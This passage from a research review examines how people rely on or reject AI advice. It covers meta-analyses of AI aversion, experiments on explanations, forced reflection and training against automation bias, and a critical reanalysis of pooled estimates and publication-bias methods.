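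Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people prefer AI to humans and when they prefer humans. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when they saw it as more capable than humans and personalisation as unnecessary. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions must hold. Otherwise, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63).

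The effects vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the contexts at the median ratings for capability and personalisation, so its averages differ slightly from those above. It also reports 80% prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain the true effect in four out of five new studies of the same kind. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

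| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personalisation | Average preference | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

If the true effects in the first row follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of new studies of that kind would find a preference for humans. The framework describes the averages well but does not reliably predict results for any particular AI product.

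Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. When personalisation seemed necessary, published studies showed more aversion to AI than unpublished ones if the AI seemed less capable, but less aversion if it seemed capable. The most recent articles in the collection are from 2022, so it provides little evidence about how people regard today's chatbots.

### Preferring a source and following its errors

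People who prefer humans to AI may still follow an AI's mistakes. A patient and her doctor may both want a human to read her scan and still accept the hospital software's mistaken report that it is clear. Many of the studies in Qin's collection measured reactions such as whether job applicants thought automated interviews were fair, or whether readers found computer-written news credible. An average of −0.50 across such studies doesn't show how often people follow wrong advice.

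A preference for AI advice isn't proof of overreliance, because it makes sense to give more weight to an algorithm that is more accurate than the available humans.

Attitudes are an imperfect guide even to whether people will use AI at all. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 46 experiments, similarly found that tourists' opinions of AI were neutral on average but their choices favoured humans.

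Attitudes help predict which people will make more errors, as in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Beck and colleagues. But this is a difference between individuals facing the same AI, so it doesn't show whether people in general would have followed a human adviser less.

### Are written scenarios too weak?

One objection to the null results is that written scenarios, or vignettes, can't produce automation bias because readers have nothing else to do and the contrary evidence is beside the advice. Skitka's research gives this some support. Her students showed no clear preference for the computer in written scenarios but often followed wrong directives in the busier flight simulator. A scenario that shows people the evidence can't test whether they would fail to look for it (weak automation bias), so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments mainly test the strong form.

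In the second experiment, participants treated the algorithm and the expert alike but did respond to the teacher's ethnic background, so the scenarios could influence their responses. This is only modest reassurance, because the effect of ethnicity did not recur among the civil servants.

The reply is less convincing for the aircraft task. Participants had to examine an image within seconds, and wrong AI advice led the younger members of the public to switch to a wrong answer in nearly a fifth of cases. The task could clearly produce errors, but how often people switched did not differ noticeably between the AI and the human analyst.

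More realistic experiments don't always find a bias towards machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a high-fidelity replica of an AI system that supports military targeting decisions. Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an abstract, apparently from the same study, that reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Some of that aversion may be sensible, because a wrong strike is worse than a missed one when many civilians are nearby.

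Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed officials who use algorithmic tools at work and similarly found that they most often combined the tool's output with their own judgement, sometimes ignored it and rarely deferred to it. But people may not notice or admit their own deference. For example, the airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough.

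Keeping the advice identical removes some of what makes AI different. A chatbot can produce a longer and more fluent argument than most coworkers would, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments a conversation persuaded far more people than a one-line hint. People may treat the labels "AI" and "human" alike and still be more easily misled by a chatbot than by a coworker.

None of these comparisons tested omission errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that participants in the aircraft task who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. We therefore don't know whether the large omission effect in Skitka's simulator is specific to machines. People who expect another person to warn them might miss just as much. Researchers could test this by comparing an alarm that fails to sound with a human lookout who fails to give a warning.

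## Experiments on explanations, forced reflection and training

Researchers have tried to help people judge AI advice better by explaining the AI's answers, making people think before they accept them, or teaching them about automation bias.

A remedy for overreliance deserves confidence only if more than one experiment has found that it works. It should also reduce how often people accept wrong advice without reducing how often they accept correct advice, since anyone can avoid a machine's errors by ignoring it. For example, a driver who ignores her navigation app won't follow it into closed streets, but she will also get stuck in traffic jams it warned her about.

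### When explanations persuade

In theory, an explanation lets people see when an AI's reasoning is faulty. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, tested this with the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, and with beer and book reviews that participants classified as positive or negative. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always following the AI would not be the best policy. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the law-school answer. Each condition had about 100 participants.

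Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the tasks. With beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw its explanation. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations led people to accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

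Book reviews were an exception, since explanations raised accuracy on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. But all participants judged the same items, and the AI was wrong on only eight reviews of each kind and seven law-school questions. With so few errors, the result for each task may depend on how convincing a few explanations were.

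Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve, possibly because they couldn't find better answers themselves.

### When explanations make checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

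They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered this prediction, and they found the same result again with 114 new participants. They had also predicted an effect in medium mazes, so their theory did not correctly predict how large a maze must be before explanations help.

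The form of the explanation mattered too. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. However, only 15 people were shown this version, and each saw only about three wrong suggestions.

The studies mainly measured how often people accepted wrong advice, which doesn't show whether they also rejected more correct advice. In an exploratory analysis, however, highlighted routes raised overall accuracy on the large mazes. The AI was right on four out of five of these mazes, so a substantial increase in rejected correct advice would probably have cancelled the gain.

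Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same theory to explain Bansal's results, suggesting that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save any effort and the law-school arguments were too hard to check. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures the effort first, because either an easy task or a difficult explanation could account for a null result. In their last study, they offer a way to measure it by asking how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. People gave up more for highlighted routes than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

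The larger problem is that few real explanations expose errors as clearly as a line through a wall. With Jabbour's heatmaps, for example, clinicians still had to work out whether the diagnosis was right.

### The average effect of explanations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons, from nine articles, of AI advice with and without explanations. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The prediction interval was −0.59 to 0.74, so the effect in a given setting could range from a clear loss of accuracy to a clear gain.

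Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles and found an average gain from explanations of 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). The two collections overlap, so Haag's analysis is more an update than an independent confirmation. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this gain is less than one point. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

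Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. It found that explanations added 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Only four studies were high-risk, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the comparisons with no AI help, studies with more concerns did not report larger gains. But Haag's ratings were lenient, because they counted a study as low-risk if its only flaw was the lack of a published protocol.

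Both meta-analyses measured accuracy, not how often people followed the AI's advice, so they can't distinguish explanations that have no effect from explanations that make people accept all advice more readily. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when it is right and lower it by 8 points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy would not change, but people would be worse at catching the AI's errors.

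### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Doctors used them before AI, for example as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of forced reflection with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, from about ten options each time. A simulated AI gave advice with explanations and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which participants could see in the picture.

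In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, and a baseline group had no AI.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove: followed wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient to remove: right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
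| Ingredient to remove: right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Full decision: followed wrong advice | n/a | 30% | 26% |
| Full decision: right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Full decision: right on all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forced reflection clearly helped people reject wrong advice about which ingredient to remove. For the full decision, the fall from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant, although people found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, on both measures.

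The table also allows a rough estimate of how people did when the AI was right. People who saw the advice from the start removed the right ingredient on 56% of all questions but only 8% of those where the AI was wrong, which implies about 72% on the others. The same calculation gives 67% for forced reflection. With it, people therefore followed wrong advice 16 percentage points less often and right advice about 5 points less often. The 5-point drop could be chance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe these forcing functions as reducing reliance on right advice.

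That is better than indiscriminate distrust, but by these estimates, forced reflection improves the choice of ingredient overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5 ÷ (5 + 19), where 5 is the loss in points when the AI is right and 19 is the gain when it is wrong). With a more accurate AI, forced reflection would lead to fewer right answers.

Some of the reduction may have come from people not seeing the advice rather than from reflection, since those who had to request it could leave it hidden. The experiment also included three exploratory designs whose results the article does not report.

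### The cost to users

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Across designs, people did better on questions with wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system less. But on average, forced reflection lowered these ratings only slightly. On five-point scales, willingness to use the system fell from 3.78 to 3.62 and trust from 3.91 to 3.72, and neither drop was statistically significant. People did find the designs that forced reflection significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

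They also report that forced reflection mainly benefited people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking). When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised this group's accuracy on the full decision from 2% to 11%, compared with a nonsignificant rise from 3% to 6% in the other half of the sample. However, the difference between those two gains could be due to chance, and the gains were similar for the choice of ingredient (21 and 17 points). The evidence that forced reflection widens the gap between these groups is therefore weak. People with a high need for cognition also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

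### Has forced reflection worked again?

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective among people with a low need for cognition, which gives some support to Buçinca's claim about individual differences.

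*To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) tested related remedies for overreliance on chatbot advice with 400 people, who answered law-school questions and estimated quantities in images. Everyone answered once alone and again after seeing the advice, which came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so people did not become much better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

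In a trial without AI, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned medical professionals to diagnose cases designed to mislead them, with or without a debiasing exercise. According to AHRQ PSNet (2019), participants believed the exercise worked, but it did not improve their accuracy.

Indirect evidence also comes from experiments that weren't designed to test forcing. Most recent experiments on reliance ask people to answer before they see the advice, and participants still often switch from right answers to wrong ones. Answering first may reduce overreliance, but it doesn't eliminate it.

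### Training, warnings and a second person

Skitka's second NASA study tested several remedies at once in the flight simulator. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. The aid failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directives.

A third of the crews were told they could check the aid's directives against their instruments, and another third were told they had to. The rest were told they had to check, and were also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

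Crews with the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.31 for those who were only told to verify directives and 2.59 for those who also learned about the errors. Even the last group followed 43% of the wrong directives. None of the remedies had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One possible reason is that seeing a directive can prompt people to check it, but they get no such prompt when the aid fails to issue one.

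The training result is weaker than Skitka reports. Skitka gives a test statistic of F = 12.80, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). (The variance between the groups is about 12.6, so Skitka may have printed that number in place of F by mistake.) The difference between the ordinary instructions and the full training is still statistically significant, at 1.25 errors with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1. But the full-training and verify-only groups were both told to check, so the added effect of learning about the errors is only the difference between those two groups, 0.72 errors. With 32 crews in each group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, although Skitka reports it as significant.

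The study also does not establish that the other remedies are useless. It compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals, and 48 crews that saw the "Verify" prompt with 48 that did not. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one error in six. A co-pilot with no arithmetic to do might also have caught more errors. Skitka does not report how the crews responded to correct directives, so the trained students may have followed fewer of those too.

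People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned that it can. In Manzey's control-room experiment, students whose aid had failed early in the session were less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which telling people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes. Together with Skitka's result, this suggests that explicit warnings can have some effect, although the two studies measured different things.

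In the 2026 trial of behavioural nudges on 72 AI-trained physicians, showing accuracy cues alongside the chatbot's advice raised average scores by 7.6 points. Skitka's "Verify" prompt was the same for every directive, so it gave no information about which ones were likely to be wrong. The accuracy cues gave physicians some indication of how far to trust the advice, which may be why they worked better. But this is a single trial, and a higher average score could mean that physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

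## What the meta-analyses show

Schemmer's and Haag's meta-analyses of AI explanations found small average effects, and Schemmer's prediction interval ran from a clear loss to a clear gain. Other meta-analyses cover reactions to AI and AI help in general, and one covers wrong advice specifically. How much we can learn from these meta-analyses depends on how much the true effect varies between studies and whether studies with disappointing results are missing.

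### Averages and the spread around them

Most meta-analyses in this field use a random-effects model, in which every study has its own true effect. The result of study *i* is then

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the difference between this study's true effect and that average, and eᵢ is sampling error, which shrinks as studies get larger. The variance of the true effects is τ² (tau squared), and its square root, τ, is their standard deviation.

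Zehnle and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments on how consumers respond to AI labels. On average, people responded worse to the AI label by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29), with a τ² of 0.25. The average is therefore almost certainly negative. But someone who is about to run a new study, or launch a new product, needs the prediction interval:

μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²) = −0.21 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 + 0.0015), or roughly −1.2 to 0.8

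SE, the standard error of the average, is 0.038 and adds little to the interval's width, nearly all of which comes from τ². The average is a poor predictor of any one study's result, because the next study could find a strong aversion to AI or a clear preference for it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one study in three would find a preference.

Researchers more often report I², the share of the observed variation between studies that comes from real differences and not from sampling error:

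I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where s² is the sampling variance of a typical study. In Zehnle's data, I² is 96%. People often take a high I² to mean that effects vary widely, but it also rises when studies get larger. If Zehnle's experiments had been a tenth of their size, I² would have been about 71%, although the true effects would have varied just as much.

High heterogeneity also makes the weights of large and small studies more equal. A random-effects model weights each study by 1 ÷ (vᵢ + τ²), where vᵢ is the study's own sampling variance. With a τ² of 0.25, an experiment with 4,000 participants gets about 1.4 times the weight of one with 40. If small studies overestimate the effect, most of that overestimate ends up in the average.

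### Looking for missing studies

When journals and researchers prefer positive results, published effects are inflated, especially in small studies. Suppose an effect does not exist, every study with a statistically significant positive result is published, and one in ten of the others is. Selective publication alone would then put the average published result about 0.43 standard errors above zero, which is 0.17 standard deviations for studies with 25 participants and 0.09 for studies with 100.

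A funnel plot shows this pattern by plotting each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies close together at the tip and small ones spread out at the base. If small studies with poor results are missing, one corner of the base will be empty.

Egger's test fits a line through the funnel plot and checks whether effects rise with the standard error. A slope can have causes other than publication bias. A laboratory that can recruit only 30 specialists may use more misleading advice than one that recruits 3,000 people online, in which case its larger effect is real. Hedges' g also creates a slight slope because its standard error grows with the effect. With 80 participants, the standard error is 0.22 if g is 0 and 0.25 if g is 1.5. High heterogeneity can also hide a real slope by scattering the points.

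Trim-and-fill is meant to correct a lopsided funnel plot. It removes the most extreme studies on one side until the rest look symmetrical, finds the new centre, then restores the removed studies and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side. This assumes that the missing studies had the most extreme results. When true effects vary widely, a funnel plot can look symmetrical even if many studies are missing, or lopsided even if none are.

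PET-PEESE uses Egger's line to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. The PET estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero. In the example above, the published average is always 0.43 times the standard error, so PET correctly gives an estimate of no effect. If PET indicates an effect, analysts switch to PEESE, which uses the squared standard error because a straight line then tends to correct too much. Both methods extrapolate beyond the data. If large and small studies tested different things, the line reflects both that difference and publication bias, and the correction may remove a real effect or even reverse its sign.

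Selection models represent publication bias directly by estimating how much less likely nonsignificant results were to be published, together with the mean effect (μ) and the between-study variance (τ²). In principle they handle heterogeneity better because it is part of the model. But they require an assumption about the shape of the distribution of true effects, usually that it is normal. If the true effects form clusters instead, a natural gap between clusters may be misattributed to missing studies.

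### The claim that wrong advice raises errors by 26%

A widely repeated figure is that wrong advice from a computer raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. It comes from a review in Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that compared people who had a computer's output with a control group or condition without it.

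Three of the four studies are about computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Hillson (1995) gave physicians ten written cases with ECGs, and half the physicians also received computer reports on the ECGs. Tsai (2003) had physicians read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern, 2009) gave junior doctors at teaching conferences a single ECG, with either no computer reading or a wrong one that reported acute ischaemia (a lack of blood supply to the heart). The fourth study, *The effect of a computerized physician order entry system* (Sowan, 2006), is a dissertation on drug orders for children in intensive care.

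| Study | Participants | Wrong decisions with the computer's output | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 40 physicians | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 |
| Tsai, 2003 | 30 physicians | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 |
| Sowan, 2006 | 36 nurses | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 |
| Southern, 2009 | 105 junior doctors | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 |
| All four | 211 people | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

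The pooled risk ratio of 1.26 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44.

Sowan's study probably doesn't belong here. It tested whether checking infusion pump settings against a computerised order, rather than a handwritten one, helped nurses spot errors. Neither Goddard's summary nor Sowan's abstract mentions any wrong advice from the computer.

Goddard seems to have counted each doctor in the Southern row twice, once for reading the ECG and once for deciding on treatment. The study had 105 participants, 56 with the wrong reading and 49 without, but the table has twice as many decisions. The percentages in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* imply that 28 doctors with the wrong reading and 20 without it saw ischaemia in the ECG. In the same two groups, 17 and 5 doctors recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood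 flow to the heart, which brings the totals to the 45 and 25 in the table.

Combining the two also hides a difference between the outcomes. The wrong reading made no significant difference to how the doctors interpreted the ECG (p = 0.62), but it raised the share who recommended revascularisation from 10% to 30%. Southern's abstract concludes that researchers who look only at diagnoses will underestimate the harm. That may be right, but it rests on one ECG and one of two outcomes.

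Correcting both problems barely changes the average. Excluding Sowan's study and using only the ECG readings from Southern's gives a risk ratio of 1.22 (1.07 to 1.40). Using only Southern's treatment decisions instead gives 1.25. The confidence intervals are harder to defend, because they are calculated as if 834 decisions by 211 people were independent. Hillson's 120 decisions, for example, appear to come from 40 physicians who each saw only three wrong or potentially wrong readings.

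The reported I² of 0% also does not establish that the four studies agree. With so few studies, the usual method gives an interval for I² of 0% to about 90%.

Four studies are also too few to test reliably for publication bias. Goddard acknowledges that there were too few for a funnel plot but includes one "for information". With four points, Egger's test has only two degrees of freedom, so the slope must be more than 4.3 times its standard error to be significant. Here it is about twice its standard error (p ≈ 0.17), which neither shows publication bias nor rules it out.

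Correcting for bias with PET is even less reliable, because the result depends heavily on how one small study's participants are counted. Applied to the four results in the table, PET gives a corrected risk ratio of 1.02, with a confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.6. Taken literally, this means wrong advice does almost no harm. But if Southern's doctors are counted only once, for their ECG readings, the corrected ratio is 1.19. The correction is therefore not useful evidence in either direction.

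The 26% figure is still broadly consistent with later experiments. A risk ratio for errors looks modest when people make many errors anyway, as they did here. The computer's output reduced accuracy from 58% to 46%, so people lost about a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right. This loss falls between those among Jabbour's clinicians and Lyell's medical students. We can't determine the size of the effect with today's AI from these four studies, since the newest is from 2009.

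Goddard also lists four studies of "negative consultations", in which a clinician had the right answer before using a computer system and a wrong one afterwards. These made up 6 to 11% of all cases, the range that Rosbach and colleagues quote. The rates are higher as a share of initially correct answers. In one study, 39.5% of diagnoses were right at first and 6% of all cases went from right to wrong, so clinicians lost about 15% of their right answers. In another, they lost about 24% (7 ÷ 29). However, none of the four studies had a control group to show how many answers would have changed without the computer, and both systems improved accuracy overall.

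No one appears to have published a bias-corrected meta-analysis of the effects of wrong advice. Such an analysis could start with the experiments that have an unaided baseline, but there are still few of them, and they measure different errors in different kinds of participants.

### Why the largest meta-analyses don't measure overreliance

Far more studies have measured whether AI help improves performance overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

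In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an automated update in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and shares almost no studies with their earlier collection.

| | 2024 | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
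| I² for the two comparisons | 93.8% and 97.7% | 92.9% and 93.8% |

The first comparison in the update uses 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The second uses only 171, from 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself.

AI agents did almost all the work. They searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. An agent from a different developer checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves. Finding no wrong numbers in 30 papers is reassuring, but it is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten.

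Neither comparison measures overreliance. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the person is right on 70. They disagree on 34 cases, of which the AI is right on 27 and the person on 7. Suppose one user never gives up a right answer but accepts only 14 of the AI's 27 corrections. Another accepts 21 corrections but also gives up all 7 of her right answers in those cases. Both score 84, which is 14 more than they would alone and 6 fewer than the AI. A meta-analysis would record the same two results for both users, even though the AI misled only the second.

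In many cases, the negative result suggests that people relied on the AI too little rather than too much. Someone who accepted everything the AI recommended would score as well as the AI, so people can fall short of a better AI only by rejecting its right answers more often than they catch its wrong ones. In the 2024 collection, the shortfall came from experiments in which the AI was better than people (−0.54). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46).

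Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both tasks, though other differences between them could also have affected the results.

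A small part of the shortfall may be an artefact of comparing the combination with the better of two scores. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment. If both scores have a standard error of 0.14, about what a group of 50 people would give, the higher one will overstate the true level by 0.08 standard deviations on average. This is too small to explain the −0.35, but it makes a combination that matches the better partner look slightly worse.

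### Small studies and the spread in the 2026 update

Egger's test showed a small-study effect in the first comparison (p < 0.001), with smaller experiments reporting larger gains from AI. Trim-and-fill added no studies, so the average stayed at 0.53. The two methods test for different patterns, and trim-and-fill may have missed absent studies because results varied so much between experiments (I² = 93%). Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that its result isn't conclusive. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which excludes unpublished work, where null results are more common. The true average gain may well be smaller than 0.53.

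For the second comparison, Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.098), but this is weaker reassurance than it seems because the test used 54 experiments rather than 451. However, publication bias is also less of a concern here. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that journals could be expected to favour experiments in which people and AI did well together, so any missing studies would probably make the true shortfall larger. Outliers had more influence, and excluding the eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall in the update to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

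The paper gives no prediction intervals, but its confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of them. When heterogeneity is this high, every experiment has a similar weight, so the standard deviation of their results is about the standard error of the average times the square root of the number of experiments. For the second comparison, that is 0.085 × √54, or 0.62. The true effect in a new experiment could then be anywhere from about −1.6 to 0.9, and the combination would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone in more than a quarter of experiments. By the same method, people would do worse with AI than alone in about a quarter of new experiments, despite the average gain of 0.53. These shares assume that the effects follow a bell curve, which the outliers make doubtful.

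The update also found larger gains in experiments where the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002), while the 2024 analysis found no difference. This doesn't overturn Haag's small average effect for explanations, because Haag compared advice with and without explanations within the same studies. The update compared separate experiments, which may differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

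Finally, the update excluded experiments in which researchers only pretended that an AI had produced the advice. This exclusion makes sense for measuring what AI can do, but it removes a common way to study wrong advice. Beck and colleagues, for instance, wrote their "AI" figures themselves. The collection is therefore poorly suited to studying how people respond when an AI is wrong, even though it contains 1,955 effect sizes.

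### What wrong advice cost in ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Beyond AI advice*, because they reanalysed individual judgments and separated cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, identifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

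Berger and colleagues mainly studied an alternative to AI advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. They compared the results with those of unaided people and with those of people who received AI advice. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the effect of the advice itself.

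| Difference in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker method compared with unaided people | +15.9 | −17.2 |
| Tie-breaker method compared with advised people | +10.4 | −11.9 |
| Advised people compared with unaided people (by subtraction) | +5.5 | −5.3 |

Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with the unaided baseline, and right advice raised it by slightly more. With these figures, advice does more good than harm if the AI is right at least half of the time. The AIs were right 77% of the time on average, which implies a net gain of about 3 points (0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3).

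Several features of the data make it uncertain how well the 5-point figure applies to other settings. Berger and colleagues appear to have given every case equal weight in this analysis, and 1,983 of the 3,220 cases come from the experiment on rearrests. Nobody can tell from a short profile whether a particular offender will be arrested again, so following a wrong prediction there is seldom automation bias. In the headline and colonoscopy datasets, they also counted the AI as wrong when it expressed uncertainty, which is unlikely to mislead many people.

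### Why follow rates of 20% and 80% can both be true

When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly stuck to their own view, and were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues describe this with two measures from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how well people distinguish a signal from noise:

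d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.43

c = −½ × [z(0.34) + z(0.20)] ≈ 0.63

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The first measure, d′, is the ability to discriminate, and 0 means none. Someone with a d′ of 0.43 who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time. The second, c, is a general reluctance to take advice when it is positive. (These values use the overall averages, while Berger and colleagues calculated them for each dataset.)

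In the chatbot experiments, Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice 80% of the time after opening the chat, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% because it includes people who would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The 20% covers only people whose own answer differed from the AI's wrong one, which in a two-option task means they were right.

Suppose 100 people see wrong advice from a chatbot, and 46 of them would have been right on their own, as in Shaw and Nave's first control group. Assume that the other 54 would all have given the same wrong answer as the chatbot. If 20% of the 46 switch, about 63 people end up with the chatbot's answer. The follow rate is then 20% if it counts only switches among people who would have been right, and about 63% if it counts everyone who ends up with the chatbot's answer.

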